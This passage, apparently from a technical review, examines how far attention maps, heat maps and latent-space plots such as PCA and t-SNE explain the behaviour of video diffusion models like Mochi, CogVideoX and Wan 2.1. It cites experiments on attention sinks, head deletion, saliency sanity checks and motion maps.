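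A picture may also show the average of all heads in a layer, which can hide differences between them. Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, trained versions of Open-Sora from scratch and measured how strongly each head concentrates on particular frames, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single frame. In one run, the average score over all 448 heads fell from 0.252 to 0.110 during training, while the score for 16 heads rose from 0.258 to 0.488. In this model size, such heads typically drew on the frame being processed or its neighbours. But deleting heads had no effect on the team's preregistered quality measure, so they do not claim that these heads matter for the video.

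### Similar maps, different videos

Wen and colleagues found the same diagonal and stripes across different models and prompts. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt using 50 varied prompts. They saved each head's map as an image, used an image classifier to extract features, and plotted them in two dimensions. Maps from the same layer clustered together, and the prompt made little difference.

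An attention pattern that appears for every prompt cannot explain why one prompt produced a car and another a dog. If attention maps contain the reason, it must be in their finer detail, most of which is lost when the maps are displayed on a screen.

Transfer experiments suggest that self-attention maps hold a video's layout and camera movement. Copied maps had turned a dog video into something close to a car video, and Wen and colleagues then tried nearly identical prompts. With the same seed, changing "a car" to "a red car" also changed the camera angle and movement. When they copied the maps from the first run, they got almost the original video with a red car in it. Copying the maps also worked when they added winter to the prompt, but gave a poor result when they replaced the car with a truck. The colour therefore seems to reach the video by another route, presumably through the values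 and the cross-attention.

They also copied one layer's maps at a time. Only copying layer 3 gave the video the composition of the source video. Copying layer 0 or layer 19 hardly changed the video. The result is striking, but they showed it for one pair of prompts and judged it by eye.

### Bright weights that do little

In some of Mochi's attention heads, the map has a single bright vertical line because nearly every token attends to the same token. Researchers call this token an attention sink, a term from language models, where the sink is usually the first token of the text. In Mochi's map, the sink looks like the most important token in the clip.

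Wen and colleagues found that sink tokens have unusually small values, so even a large attention weight on them passes on very little. When they set the output of every sink head (about 4% of all heads) to zero, the video kept its quality. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, damaged it. The sinks lie at random places in the image, mostly in the first latent frame, and they occur in the same heads across 14 prompts. In Mochi's last two layers, more than 80% of the heads have them.

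A bright column can also mark a token that matters to the output. Mochi and HunyuanVideo concentrate their attention to text on a marker at the start of the prompt, which looks like another sink. But removing the features of all the other text tokens barely changed Mochi's video of a flower opening. Every token in Mochi's text encoder can draw on the whole prompt, so the marker may already summarise it.

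In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) masked the token that received the most attention, called a sink, in each head of a middle layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. They did this at every denoising step. Over 553 prompts, an automatic score for how well the image fits the prompt stayed the same, but the images changed about six times as much as when they masked random tokens. A sink can thus be irrelevant to whether the output is good and still affect which of many good outputs the model produces. We would need to know about that second effect to explain the model's decision.

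### Dark weights that matter: layers 44 and 45

Most of the area in Mochi's attention maps is dark because most attention weights are small, but even the weakest weights affect the video. Wen and colleagues ran each denoising step twice, first to find the weakest weights in every head and then with those weights masked. Masking just the weakest 10% in all layers made the video pixelated.

They then masked one layer at a time. Masking the weakest 20% of weights caused no visible harm in most layers, but clearly damaged the video in layers 44 and 45. When they left those two layers intact, they could mask 70% of the weights in the other 46 and still get a reasonably good result.

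The maps of layers 44 and 45 look like those of the other layers. The researchers also plotted the weakest weights separately and found no distinctive pattern. Someone who used the maps to decide which layers to simplify would have had no reason to exclude these two.

Part of the difficulty is that an attention map shows the weights but not the values they multiply. Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.98 and token B a weight of 0.02, and one component of their value vectors is 1 for A and 100 for B. Then A adds 0.98 to that component of the output and B adds 2, although B is almost black on the map. Small weights can also add up. If the weights in a row are nearly equal, the smallest 20% of them make up almost a fifth of the total. The paper does not identify the cause in layers 44 and 45, and nobody knows whether either effect is responsible.

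The masking pictures all come from the flower prompt, so they are limited evidence, but a variant of Mochi had the same weakness with a prompt about an astronaut on a horse. Resetting and retraining the last four layers of that variant, with the rest of the model frozen, removed the sinks, and masking 20% then did no harm. So the weak weights in those layers probably mattered because of how the original training happened to go, not because video generation requires them.

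Layer 44 also strongly influences which video the model generates. Dividing its attention scores by 0.2 before the softmax, which makes large weights larger and small ones smaller, produced a very different video of the same flower, usually of good quality.

### Using the patterns to save time

HunyuanVideo takes about fifty minutes to generate a five-second 720p clip on one A800 graphics card, and attention accounts for 81% of that time. Chen and colleagues use the recurring patterns in attention maps to reduce it. Their software has four shortcuts for each head. It can skip the head, or compute only the diagonal, only the parallel stripes or only the vertical lines. On a few sample prompts, it measures how far each shortcut's output is from that of full attention and adds a penalty for computing time. It picks the shortcut with the lowest total, or keeps full attention if every total is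 above a set limit. The choices stay fixed for all later prompts.

| Model | Time with full attention | Time with shortcuts | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX1.5 | 901 s | 511 s | 1.76× |
| HunyuanVideo | 3,166 s | 1,715 s | 1.85× |
| Wan 2.1 (faster card) | 1,935 s | 1,228 s | 1.58× |

The videos stay fairly close to the originals. The researchers got their list of shortcuts from the attention maps, but the software selects where to use each one based on the error in the output. This is a sensible precaution, given what happened with layers 44 and 45.

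### Following a point through the clip

A bright stripe in the attention map between two frames could mean that the network is following an object, or that each token attends to the same position in the later frame, whatever is there. Nam and colleagues built a test called DiffTrack to distinguish these possibilities. They generated 100 videos with CogVideoX-2B, half with moving animals and half with a moving camera, and used a separate tracking program to follow points from the first frame. They then compared the query at each point with all the keys in a later frame and counted the position with the highest score as the model's match.

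Queries and keys matched points better than the features that come out of the attention layers. The ranking of layers combined three measures: how often the match is right, how large the largest attention weight is, and how much attention goes to other frames. The 20 best combinations of layer and denoising step all used the same layer. Matching improved as the noise decreased, then got slightly worse at the end.

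All three measures are necessary because some layers give large weights to wrong matches. These layers link each point to its original position in every frame, even when the object has moved, because positional information dominates their queries and keys. Other layers match points correctly, but about half their attention goes to the text, so the matches influence the video less.

Attention in the good layers is accurate enough to track points in real footage. On the DAVIS benchmark, CogVideoX-5B reached an average accuracy of 46.9%, compared with 42.1% for the best of the other image and video models in the comparison. CogVideoX-2B scored 46.3%, but a version that its developers had fine-tuned to start from a still image scored only 16.4%. *Denoise to Track* (2025) reports that the attention heads of the small Wan 2.1 model differ so much that averaging them over a layer weakens the matching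 signal.

To find out whether the matching affects generation, Nam and colleagues set the weights between frames to zero in three of the best layers and had the model predict the noise both with and without this damage. They then pushed the generation away from the damaged prediction:

guided = normal + s·(normal − damaged)

where s sets the strength. Viewers preferred the resulting videos to the ordinary ones for motion in 85% of comparisons with CogVideoX-2B and 59% with CogVideoX-5B. This supports the view that these layers affect motion. It is indirect evidence, though, since viewers judged the improved videos and not videos made with the weights missing.

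### Heads that fix the motion too early

*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* uses attention maps to explain physics violations in generated videos. Its main example is a video, generated by the small Wan 2.1, of a basketball falling onto a wooden floor and bouncing. The maps show the cross-attention weights from all video tokens to the word "basketball", arranged by frame. At the first of 50 denoising steps, the weights look random. By step 3 each frame has several bright regions, at about step 5 only one remains, and by step 7 the ball's whole path is visible. Like the faint routes in the clean estimates, several bright regions do not by themselves prove that the model is comparing options.

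Only some heads show this path. The researchers grouped the cross-attention heads by how quickly their maps settle on the final path and by their estimated contribution to the predicted velocity at the ball's location. They then zeroed each group's output and regenerated the video.

| Path visible in the map | Estimated contribution | Result of deleting the group |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | The ball's path collapses |
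| Yes | Low | The start shifts slightly, the path stays the same |
| No | High | Shape and path stay the same |
| No | Low | The ball stops moving, unless the heads in the first two layers are kept |

Some heads have maps that clearly show the ball's path, yet the ball still follows that path when they are deleted. The paper suggests that other heads write the motion into the activations and that these heads only read it. In the last row, some heads in the first two layers seem to be necessary for motion, although their maps give no sign of it. The results held for most of the other prompts and seeds tested. Deleting a group shows only whether the remaining heads can produce the motion without it, so the heads in the second row may still do some work that others duplicate.

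The network uses cross-attention to determine what to draw and self-attention to keep the ball's path consistent across frames. Wan marks a token's position by rotating its query and key through angles that depend on its frame, row and column. The attention score, which is the product of a query and a key, depends on position only through the difference between their angles, and it tends to fall as the distance between the tokens grows. Most self-attention maps in the study are therefore brightest at the same spot in every frame, like those from the misleading layers that Nam and colleagues found in CogVideoX.

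In one failed video, the ball bounces in mid-air and then hangs there. Researchers traced the error by scoring each candidate region on how strongly it and the regions in other frames draw on each other. In latent frame 14, a low position scored higher at step 2. By step 3, the ball's position in frame 10 had stabilised higher up, and a nearby high position in frame 14 outscored the low one by 0.33 to 0.21. On this account, the ball's position settles early in a few frames, and the model then places the ball close to it in neighbouring frames, even when a position further away would be physically better.

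The proposed fix is to shrink the rotation angles for rows and columns during the first five steps, so that distance has less effect. On 343 test prompts, this raised the share of videos that obey everyday physics from 29.5% to 39.9%. With additional fine-tuning it reached 42.0%, compared with 35.6% for fine-tuning alone. This is decent evidence that position encoding contributes to the failures, but it does not confirm the explanation about frame 14, because the fix changes every self-attention head at once. Rewriting the prompts in more detail helped even more, raising the share to 44.3%, so early locking is very unlikely to be the only cause. The two measures together raised the share to 58.9%.

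### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers had this argument years earlier. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers that process words in order with a recurrent network, then use attention to combine the results. If the attention weights explained a prediction, words with large weights should also matter most by other measures, and different weights should give a different prediction. Jain and Wallace found that neither was reliably true. The average rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure of importance ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one hostile film review, most of the weight was on "waste", but they found that other weights, which emphasised "was" instead, gave the same prediction.

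Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these alternative weights did not come from a trained model. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, with the rest of the network held fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fairer test would be to train a whole second model that makes the same predictions with different weights. They managed this on several datasets, but their weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They then used both the original weights and their alternatives to guide a simple model that sees each word on its own. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.700 with the alternative ones and 0.863 with equal weights, so the original weights contained useful information about the words.

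They also pointed out that some tasks hardly needed attention. On one news dataset, a model with equal attention weights scored 0.960, while the normal model with learned weights scored 0.964. In such cases, they wrote, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one.

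Papers still disagree on whether this question is settled. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats it as settled, with attention maps used to form hypotheses and head deletion used to test them. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls it contested and notes that the early studies mostly used classifiers.

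Classifiers are a special case because their output is so small. Wiegreffe and Pinter observed that a model that reduces a 179-word review to one number can reach that number with many different attention weights. A video latent has about two million numbers, which leaves much less room for different weights to produce the same output, and copying the car's maps did replace the dog video almost entirely. Attention maps as a whole clearly affect what a video model produces, but that doesn't make a given map a faithful explanation. The basketball heads in the second row of the table seem to offer a highly plausible explanation because they trace the ball's path frame by frame, but removing them doesn't change that path.

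## Can heat maps show which words and regions mattered?

A heat map scores each region of an image or video and shows the scores as colours laid over the picture. The maps of attention to the word "basketball" are one kind. Researchers first made heat maps for image classifiers, to find out which pixels raised a class score. For a video generator, the aim is to find out which word in the prompt shaped which part of the clip. The classifier methods are a good place to start because researchers have tested them for longer and found that some fail badly.

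### Occlusion, gradients and Grad-CAM

The most direct method is occlusion. The researcher covers part of the image, runs the classifier again, records how much the score drops, and repeats this for every other part. Because occlusion changes the input, it measures a real effect. It is also slow and can miss parts that matter. If a dog's head and its tail are each enough for the label "dog", covering either one hardly changes the score. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026) describes video versions, which use masks that cover a region for a stretch of time.

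Gradient maps are much faster. For an image x and a class score S(x), the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

which gives, for every pixel, how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all of these at once. But the effect of a slight change can be very different from the effect of removing something. Take f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2. The function is flat there, so the gradient is zero and the map would leave this input dark. Yet setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

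Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input, then multiplying by the distance between them. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the result is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct. With a baseline of 1 the result would be 0, so whoever uses the method has to decide which value represents the absence of a feature. This is hard even for a pixel, because black can be part of the image as well as a stand-in for absence.

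Grad-CAM applies gradients to the last convolutional layer of a classifier, which has a coarse grid of values A_k for each of its channels k. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight α_k, and then computes

map = ReLU(Σ α_k·A_k)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The map is blurry but specific to a class. To get sharper pictures, many people used guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, or multiplied its result by the Grad-CAM map (guided Grad-CAM).

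### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some heat maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no classifier. To test whether the maps depend on what a network has learned, they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps at each stage. A map that explains the trained network's decision should change as the learned weights are lost.

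| Method | Map after scrambling the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Stays almost the same |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Stays almost the same |
| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | The object stays visible, but the signs of the pixel scores no longer match |

The methods in the last row show why looking at the maps is not enough. They multiply the image by another factor, so the outline of a bird remains visible even when that factor is random. The result also depends somewhat on how the maps are compared. On one measure of structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps stayed nearly as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

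In a related test, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in the image, although the digit's shape was now unrelated to the label.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could produce this result. If an image contains a single digit on an empty background, reasonable maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight the digit. They therefore put two photographs side by side in each image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a certain group of classes. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one, so it passed the test. They agree that a map has to depend on the model, but they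 think the test may be too weak to show which of two methods is better.

Later papers mostly treat the test as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that coloured pixels at random, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version that scrambles the network from the output layer downwards, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the shortcomings and uses the test only as a complementary check. The test is still useful when a map looks suspicious. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) can resemble edge detection, so the paper compares maps from a trained and a fully scrambled network on 100 images. The highlighted regions overlapped by only about 4%, so the maps do depend on what the network learned.

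### From class scores to words

The usual starting point for image generators is DAAM, which Tang and colleagues published in 2022. It combines a word's cross-attention maps from layers with different resolutions into a single heat map. It works for verbs and adjectives as well as nouns, but it was designed for an older kind of network, the U-Net, and only covers words in the prompt. Adding a word to get a map for it would change the image.

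Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, found a way around this problem for diffusion transformers. They used the image generator Flux, in which text and image tokens share the same attention layers. The user lists single words, such as "dragon", "sky" and "rock", and the text encoder turns each into a concept token. In every layer, Flux computes their queries, keys and values with the matrices it already uses for text. The concept tokens draw on the image tokens and on one another, then go through the rest of the layer as prompt tokens do. The image and prompt tokens cannot draw on the concept tokens, so adding them does not change the image.

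For the heat map, the software takes the attention output o_x of each image token and the attention output o_c of each concept token, and computes

softmax(o_x·o_cᵀ)

with the softmax running over the concepts. If a patch of the image scores 3 for "dog", 1 for "grass" and 0 for "sky", the map gives it 0.84 for "dog", 0.11 for "grass" and 0.04 for "sky". The final map is an average over the last 10 of the 18 layers that have separate streams for text and image.

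Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs with outlines of the main object. They encoded each photograph, added noise up to the middle of the schedule, ran it through Flux, and supplied the object's name and a few background words. They counted every patch with an above-average score as part of the object. In the table, overlap is the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

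| Method | Network | Patches correct (%) | Average overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | CLIP (matches images to text) | 64.4 | 40.8 |
| Cross-attention | Flux | 74.9 | 59.9 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 78.5 | 64.6 |
| Self-attention | DINO (image features only) | 82.0 | 69.4 |
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 83.1 | 71.0 |

Most of the improvement over cross-attention in Flux seems to come from comparing attention outputs, which include the values that attention maps leave out. However, Nam and colleagues found that queries and keys worked better than outputs for following a point from frame to frame. Letting the concept tokens draw on each other also helped, and the overlap fell to 62.0% without it.

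DINO's maps don't use a word, yet they score almost as well as ConceptAttention's, because finding the one prominent object in a photograph is enough. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that the word affected the map. Photographs with several kinds of object are a better test of that. On these, ConceptAttention's overlap was 51.4%, compared with 27.0% for cross-attention in Flux and 11.0% for DAAM.

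### Maps for motion

*ConceptAttention* also works on video generators, according to its conference abstract. But unlike a map for "dog", a map for "walking" should highlight whatever is walking only in the frames where it walks. *MotionMatcher* (2025) points out that cross-attention maps have particular trouble with motion that involves no change of position, such as rotation.

Jun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps*, combined queries and keys with attention outputs. In each frame, their software compares the word's key with the queries of all the video tokens and uses the highest-scoring token to represent the word. On a video dataset with labelled objects, this token was inside the right object 95.44% of the time, although the rest of the attention map was often unclear. The team tested two objects per video, one near the centre and one near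 the edge. The figure needs some caution because a large object is easy to hit by chance.

Next, the software takes the dot product of the chosen token's attention output with that of every video token. Suppose the chosen token has the output (2, 1). A token with (2, 0) scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4, one with (0, 1) scores 1, and one with (−1, 0) scores −2. The table of dot products between all pairs of tokens is the Gram matrix. These scores are one of its columns, so the team calls the method GramCol. Since it compares video tokens with each other, it needs no softmax over a list of words. ConceptAttention's values depend on which words are listed. If we added "puppy" to the example above and the patch also scored 3 for that word, its value for "dog" would fall from 0.84 to 0.46, with no change in the image.

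For motion words, the software also selects attention heads. It treats each frame's tokens as a cluster and measures how far apart the clusters are compared with the spread within them. In each layer it keeps the five heads with the greatest separation, on the assumption that heads whose activations differ most between frames carry the most information about motion. The average of the selected heads' GramCol maps is the Interpretable Motion-Attentive Map, or IMAP.

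The motion test used 504 real clips with a stationary camera and 150 motion words. OpenAI's language model o3-pro received 12 frames from each clip with their heat maps and graded five qualities, including whether the map highlights the right place and the right time. The scores below are averages of the five grades, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Video model | Cross-attention | ConceptAttention | IMAP |
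|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Wan 2.1, large | 0.43 | not tested | 0.51 |
| Wan 2.1, small | 0.43 | not tested | 0.43 |

IMAP is clearly ahead on the first two models but no better than cross-attention on the small Wan model, which many other experiments on video generators use. Jun and colleagues couldn't insert extra concept tokens into Wan, so they used the verbs in each clip's caption.

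The judge's overall grades agree fairly well with people's, with a correlation of 0.75. For timing, the correlation is only 0.44, so the judge is least reliable on the quality that distinguishes a motion map from an object map. IMAP's timing score on CogVideoX-5B is 0.48, compared with 0.68 for place. The result also depends heavily on how many heads the software keeps. Keeping five heads per layer gave the 0.62, while keeping three or ten gave 0.49.

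GramCol can also outline ordinary objects without selecting motion heads. On 343 videos with 124 kinds of object, its average overlap was 28.9%, compared with 25.0% for ConceptAttention and 16.8% for cross-attention. Networks trained specifically for this task reached about 60%.

### Landing on the object

These scores measure localisation, meaning whether the map highlights the thing the word names. A map can do this perfectly without showing what caused the thing to appear.

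The benchmarks use real photographs and clips, which the generator receives with noise added, so a dog, for example, is in the picture before the network processes anything. A good heat map on these benchmarks shows that the network's activations distinguish the dog from the grass, which is the kind of evidence a probe gives. It can't show why a generator would put a dog there when making its own video.

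ConceptAttention is also limited by its design, because its concept tokens cannot affect the image. A map for "dragon" is therefore computed partly from activations that had no influence on the dragon. These may resemble the activations of the prompt tokens that did influence it, but that would need a separate test.

GramCol uses the word only to choose a token that represents it, then highlights whatever resembles that token. Two patches of the same dog probably resemble each other even in a poorly trained network, so one well-placed token could be enough to produce a convincing outline. Jun and colleagues checked for false matches and found that the maps could distinguish a snowy mountain from a snowfield, and often one moving object from similar ones that stayed still. This makes the maps more credible for locating objects, but doesn't show what caused the model to generate them.

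Another problem is that the maps are unclear in the early denoising steps, so Jun and colleagues leave those steps out. With 50 steps, the maps from CogVideoX-5B showed watermark-like shapes at steps 0 and 5 that were not in the video, and remained noisy until about step 15. But Newman and colleagues could see the elf's route within the first 10 to 15% of steps. If the motion in CogVideoX settles that early, an IMAP shows the motion only after the model has fixed it.

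In the most telling failure that Jun and colleagues report, the generated video lacks the motion requested in the prompt, but the IMAP for the motion word still highlights the object that should have moved. Someone who saw only the map would conclude that the video showed the motion. In other failures, the thrower of a ball is outside the frame and the map highlights the fox that catches it, or no driver is visible and the map for "driving" highlights the body of the car.

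Some models don't allow heat maps for individual words. SANA-Video uses a language model as its text encoder and puts a template before the prompt, with an instruction to write an improved version of it. With this setup, Jun and colleagues could not tell which text token belonged to which word.

### Deleting what the map highlights

To show that a highlighted part matters, researchers have to remove it and compare the effect with that of removing something else. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) did this for networks that analyse images, using a method that draws a picture of what each attention head contributes. When the input was a photograph with a flower laid over it, deleting the heads whose pictures resembled the flower moved the network's output back towards that of the plain photograph faster than deleting random heads did. The pictures therefore identified heads that mattered.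 But in another test, deleting some heads whose pictures were close to the input had little effect, probably because other heads made up for them.

In a seemingly similar comparison, Jun and colleagues got an IMAP score of 0.44 using five random heads per layer and 0.62 using the selected heads. They present this as evidence that the selection is faithful, but they changed only which heads they used to draw the map. All the heads kept working in the generator, so the experiment shows that the selected heads make better maps but doesn't test whether the video needs them.

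For video generators, *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* comes closest to the right experiment by deleting the basketball heads, since each head's map of attention to "basketball" is in effect a heat map for that word. The group essential to the ball's motion was smaller than the groups whose maps showed no path, so its effect was not just a matter of size. When the researchers deleted almost all the heads without a visible path at once, sparing those in the first two layers, the ball changed in size but moved much as before. Results were similar for a wooden block sliding down a slope. So the heads that matter for motion seem to be among those with a visible path, apart from some in the first two layers.

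The same study shows how the weakness of gradients carries over to generators. In place of a class score, the researchers' attribution patching used a measure of how strongly the predicted velocity at the ball's location points in the direction that the prompt shifts it. To estimate the effect of replacing a head's output with its average, they multiplied the gradient of this score by the change in the output. For min(x, 1), the same method would estimate the effect of changing x from 2 to 0 as −2 × 0 = 0, although the true change is −1. An important head could therefore look unimportant. Some heads also had high estimates even though deleting them left the ball's path intact, apparently because they affect the ball's appearance and the score covers everything at the ball's location.

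*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) sets three conditions for drawing causal conclusions from actually deleting a head. The software must remove the head's output before the layer mixes the heads together, the measure must be continuous and have room to change, and the effect must exceed that of deleting comparable heads, on data not used to choose the head. The basketball study meets the first condition because it removes each head's separate contribution. It fails the second because the researchers judged the regenerated videos by eye. Ha and colleagues' null result came from a preregistered measure, but, as Wu and Summa say of their own deletions, such a result can only rule out that the deleted part is necessary for the measured outcome.

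No published study seems to have taken a word's heat map for a generated video, blocked the highlighted tokens' access to that word, and measured how the clip changes, although the tools to do this exist. For classifiers, researchers test heat maps by adding pixels to a blurred image in order of their heat-map scores and plotting how quickly the class score rises. In a video model, one could block a word's influence on the highest-scoring tenth of the video tokens during the first few denoising steps, then do the same for a random tenth and for an equally large region on a different object. If the map is faithful, blocking the highlighted tokens should disrupt the motion much more than either control.

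An easier experiment would be to remove the word from the prompt, keep the seed, and compare the regions that change to those the heat map highlights. The two may not match well. In the "red car" experiment of Wen and colleagues, adding "red" also changed the camera angle, but a heat map for "red" that scored perfectly on localisation would have highlighted only the car.

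## Can a latent space be drawn as a map?

A heat map describes one video at a time. To see how a model organises many videos, researchers plot each one as a point and look for groups. They often pick a layer and a noise level and average the activations over all tokens. In the small Wan 2.1, this turns each video into 1,536 numbers, which are its coordinates in a 1,536-dimensional space called a latent space. A screen has only two dimensions, so the plot loses most of what distinguishes the videos, and methods for reducing the dimensions differ in what they keep.

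### Directions of greatest variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, called the first principal component. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. A PCA plot usually shows the first two components. Each component is a weighted sum of the original numbers, so anyone can work out why a point is where it is and how much of the total variance the plot keeps.

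A direction with a large variance may have nothing to do with the question, however. Suppose half the videos show a ball rolling left and half a ball rolling right. Along one axis, the activations have a variance of 100 that is unrelated to the ball's direction and might reflect the lighting. Along a second axis, each class has a variance of 1, and the class means are +2 and −2. The distance between the means adds 2² = 4, so the total variance on the second axis is 5. The first principal component is then the first axis, and it keeps

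100 / (100 + 5) ≈ 95%

of the variance. Plotted along it, the two classes overlap completely. Yet a threshold at 0 on the second axis classifies 97.7% of the videos correctly if each class follows a normal distribution, because 0 is two standard deviations from either mean.

If there were only two axes, plotting both would reveal the classes, but with 1,536, dozens may have a variance above 5, in which case the useful one won't be in the plot. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case with 3,450 human genomes. The first two components held 5.8% of the variance, and one group that overlapped with others in the plot was separate from them along the third component. Overlap in a PCA plot is therefore no evidence that the activations lack information about the classes. A linear probe avoids this problem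 because it uses the class labels to look for an axis that separates the classes.

### Keeping neighbours close

The method t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, dates from 2008. It tries to place each point near the points that were its closest neighbours in the original space. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give the full objective. The software first converts distances into probabilities. Seen from point x_i, the probability that x_j is its neighbour is

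p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_j − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_k − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²)

where k runs over all points except i. The width σ_i is small where points are crowded and large where they are sparse, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses that number, called the perplexity. Each pair then gets one weight, P_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points. For the positions y in the plot, the corresponding weight is

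Q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_k≠l (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

and the software moves the points around to minimise

Σ P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij)

The method searches for an arrangement in which pairs that were close in the data are also close in the plot. Separating two close neighbours adds a large penalty because their P is large. P is near zero for all pairs that were far apart, so the penalty does little to preserve differences between large distances.

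UMAP, published in 2018, belongs to the same family. De Bodt and colleagues describe both methods as physical systems in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters are more compact.

### What the plots distort

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on artificial data whose structure they knew.

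| Data | t-SNE plot |
|---|---|
| Two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other | Both look about the same size |
| Three clusters of 50 points, one pair five times as far apart as another | Correct layout at perplexity 50, equal distances at lower values |
| The same with 200 points per cluster | No perplexity they tried gives the correct layout |
| 500 random points in 100 dimensions | Distinct clumps at perplexity 2 |

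The first result follows from σ_i, which evens out differences in density.

Bergam and colleagues proved that you can't tell from a t-SNE plot how strongly the data are clustered, either. If σ = 1 and a point has two neighbours, at distances 1 and 2, the formula gives them probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. Adding 96 to both squared distances puts the neighbours at 9.85 and 10, which makes them almost equally far away. But both exponentials shrink by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. In the same way, for any clustered dataset there is another that has almost no clusters but allows exactly the same t-SNE plots. The team built one for gene data from 2,638 blood cells, and UMAP's plots of the two datasets also looked much alike.

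The same property can also help t-SNE find clusters that noise would otherwise obscure, because independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Earlier proofs showed that sufficiently well-separated clusters in the data appear as clusters in the plot. The problem is inferring the data's structure from the plot.

Researchers disagree about whether t-SNE is suitable for finding outliers, which matters to anyone looking for odd generations in a large batch. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA separated most of the frauds from the other records, while t-SNE mixed them in, and the team considers t-SNE the wrong tool for finding outliers. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists finding outliers among the tasks that suit both methods, and cites a study in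 which people did this task best with them. How visible outliers are presumably depends on the dataset, so it makes sense to check a PCA plot as well.

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics and found that many used t-SNE or UMAP to compare the distances between clusters or the densities of clusters, which neither method preserves. The choice of method went unexplained in 44% of the papers. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed twelve practitioners, three of whom used UMAP because they feared reviewers would criticise anything else.

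Even the neighbours in these plots are unreliable. *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings* (Han, 2026) measured the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the original data that were still among its ten nearest in the plot, corrected for chance. On four large collections, the best of seven methods kept between 12% and 46%. Han also tested the common rule that t-SNE preserves local structure and PCA preserves the overall layout. On 70,000 handwritten digits, t-SNE was more faithful for neighbourhoods of up to 20% of the data, and PCA was more faithful for larger ones. But the rule held firmly on only six of twelve large datasets, and t-SNE was better at both on a set of shopping records.

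Some error is unavoidable. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) proved in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that for nearly all possible patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed to preserve them grows with the logarithm of the number of points. But nearly all possible patterns are random, and real videos are probably more orderly, so we need a measurement like Han's to judge how much error a particular plot contains.

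De Bodt and colleagues recommend using such plots to form hypotheses and then testing these on the original data. Their advice also applies to plots of video models, such as Esmati and colleagues' t-SNE plot of physically plausible and implausible videos.

### Counting shared neighbours

King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026), in *Gen4U*, compared neighbours in the full space. The team works at Google DeepMind and could open Veo 3, and it tested Wan 2.2 as well. It took 1,024 real videos with captions, added noise, and passed each through the model once with a generic prompt such as "A video of a scene". Averaging a layer's activations over all tokens gave one point per video. A language model, Gemma 2, turned each caption into a point in a separate space. For every video i, the team listed the ten nearest neighbours in the video model's space, A_i, and in the language model's space, B_i,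 and computed

agreement = (1/N) Σ |A_i ∩ B_i| / 10

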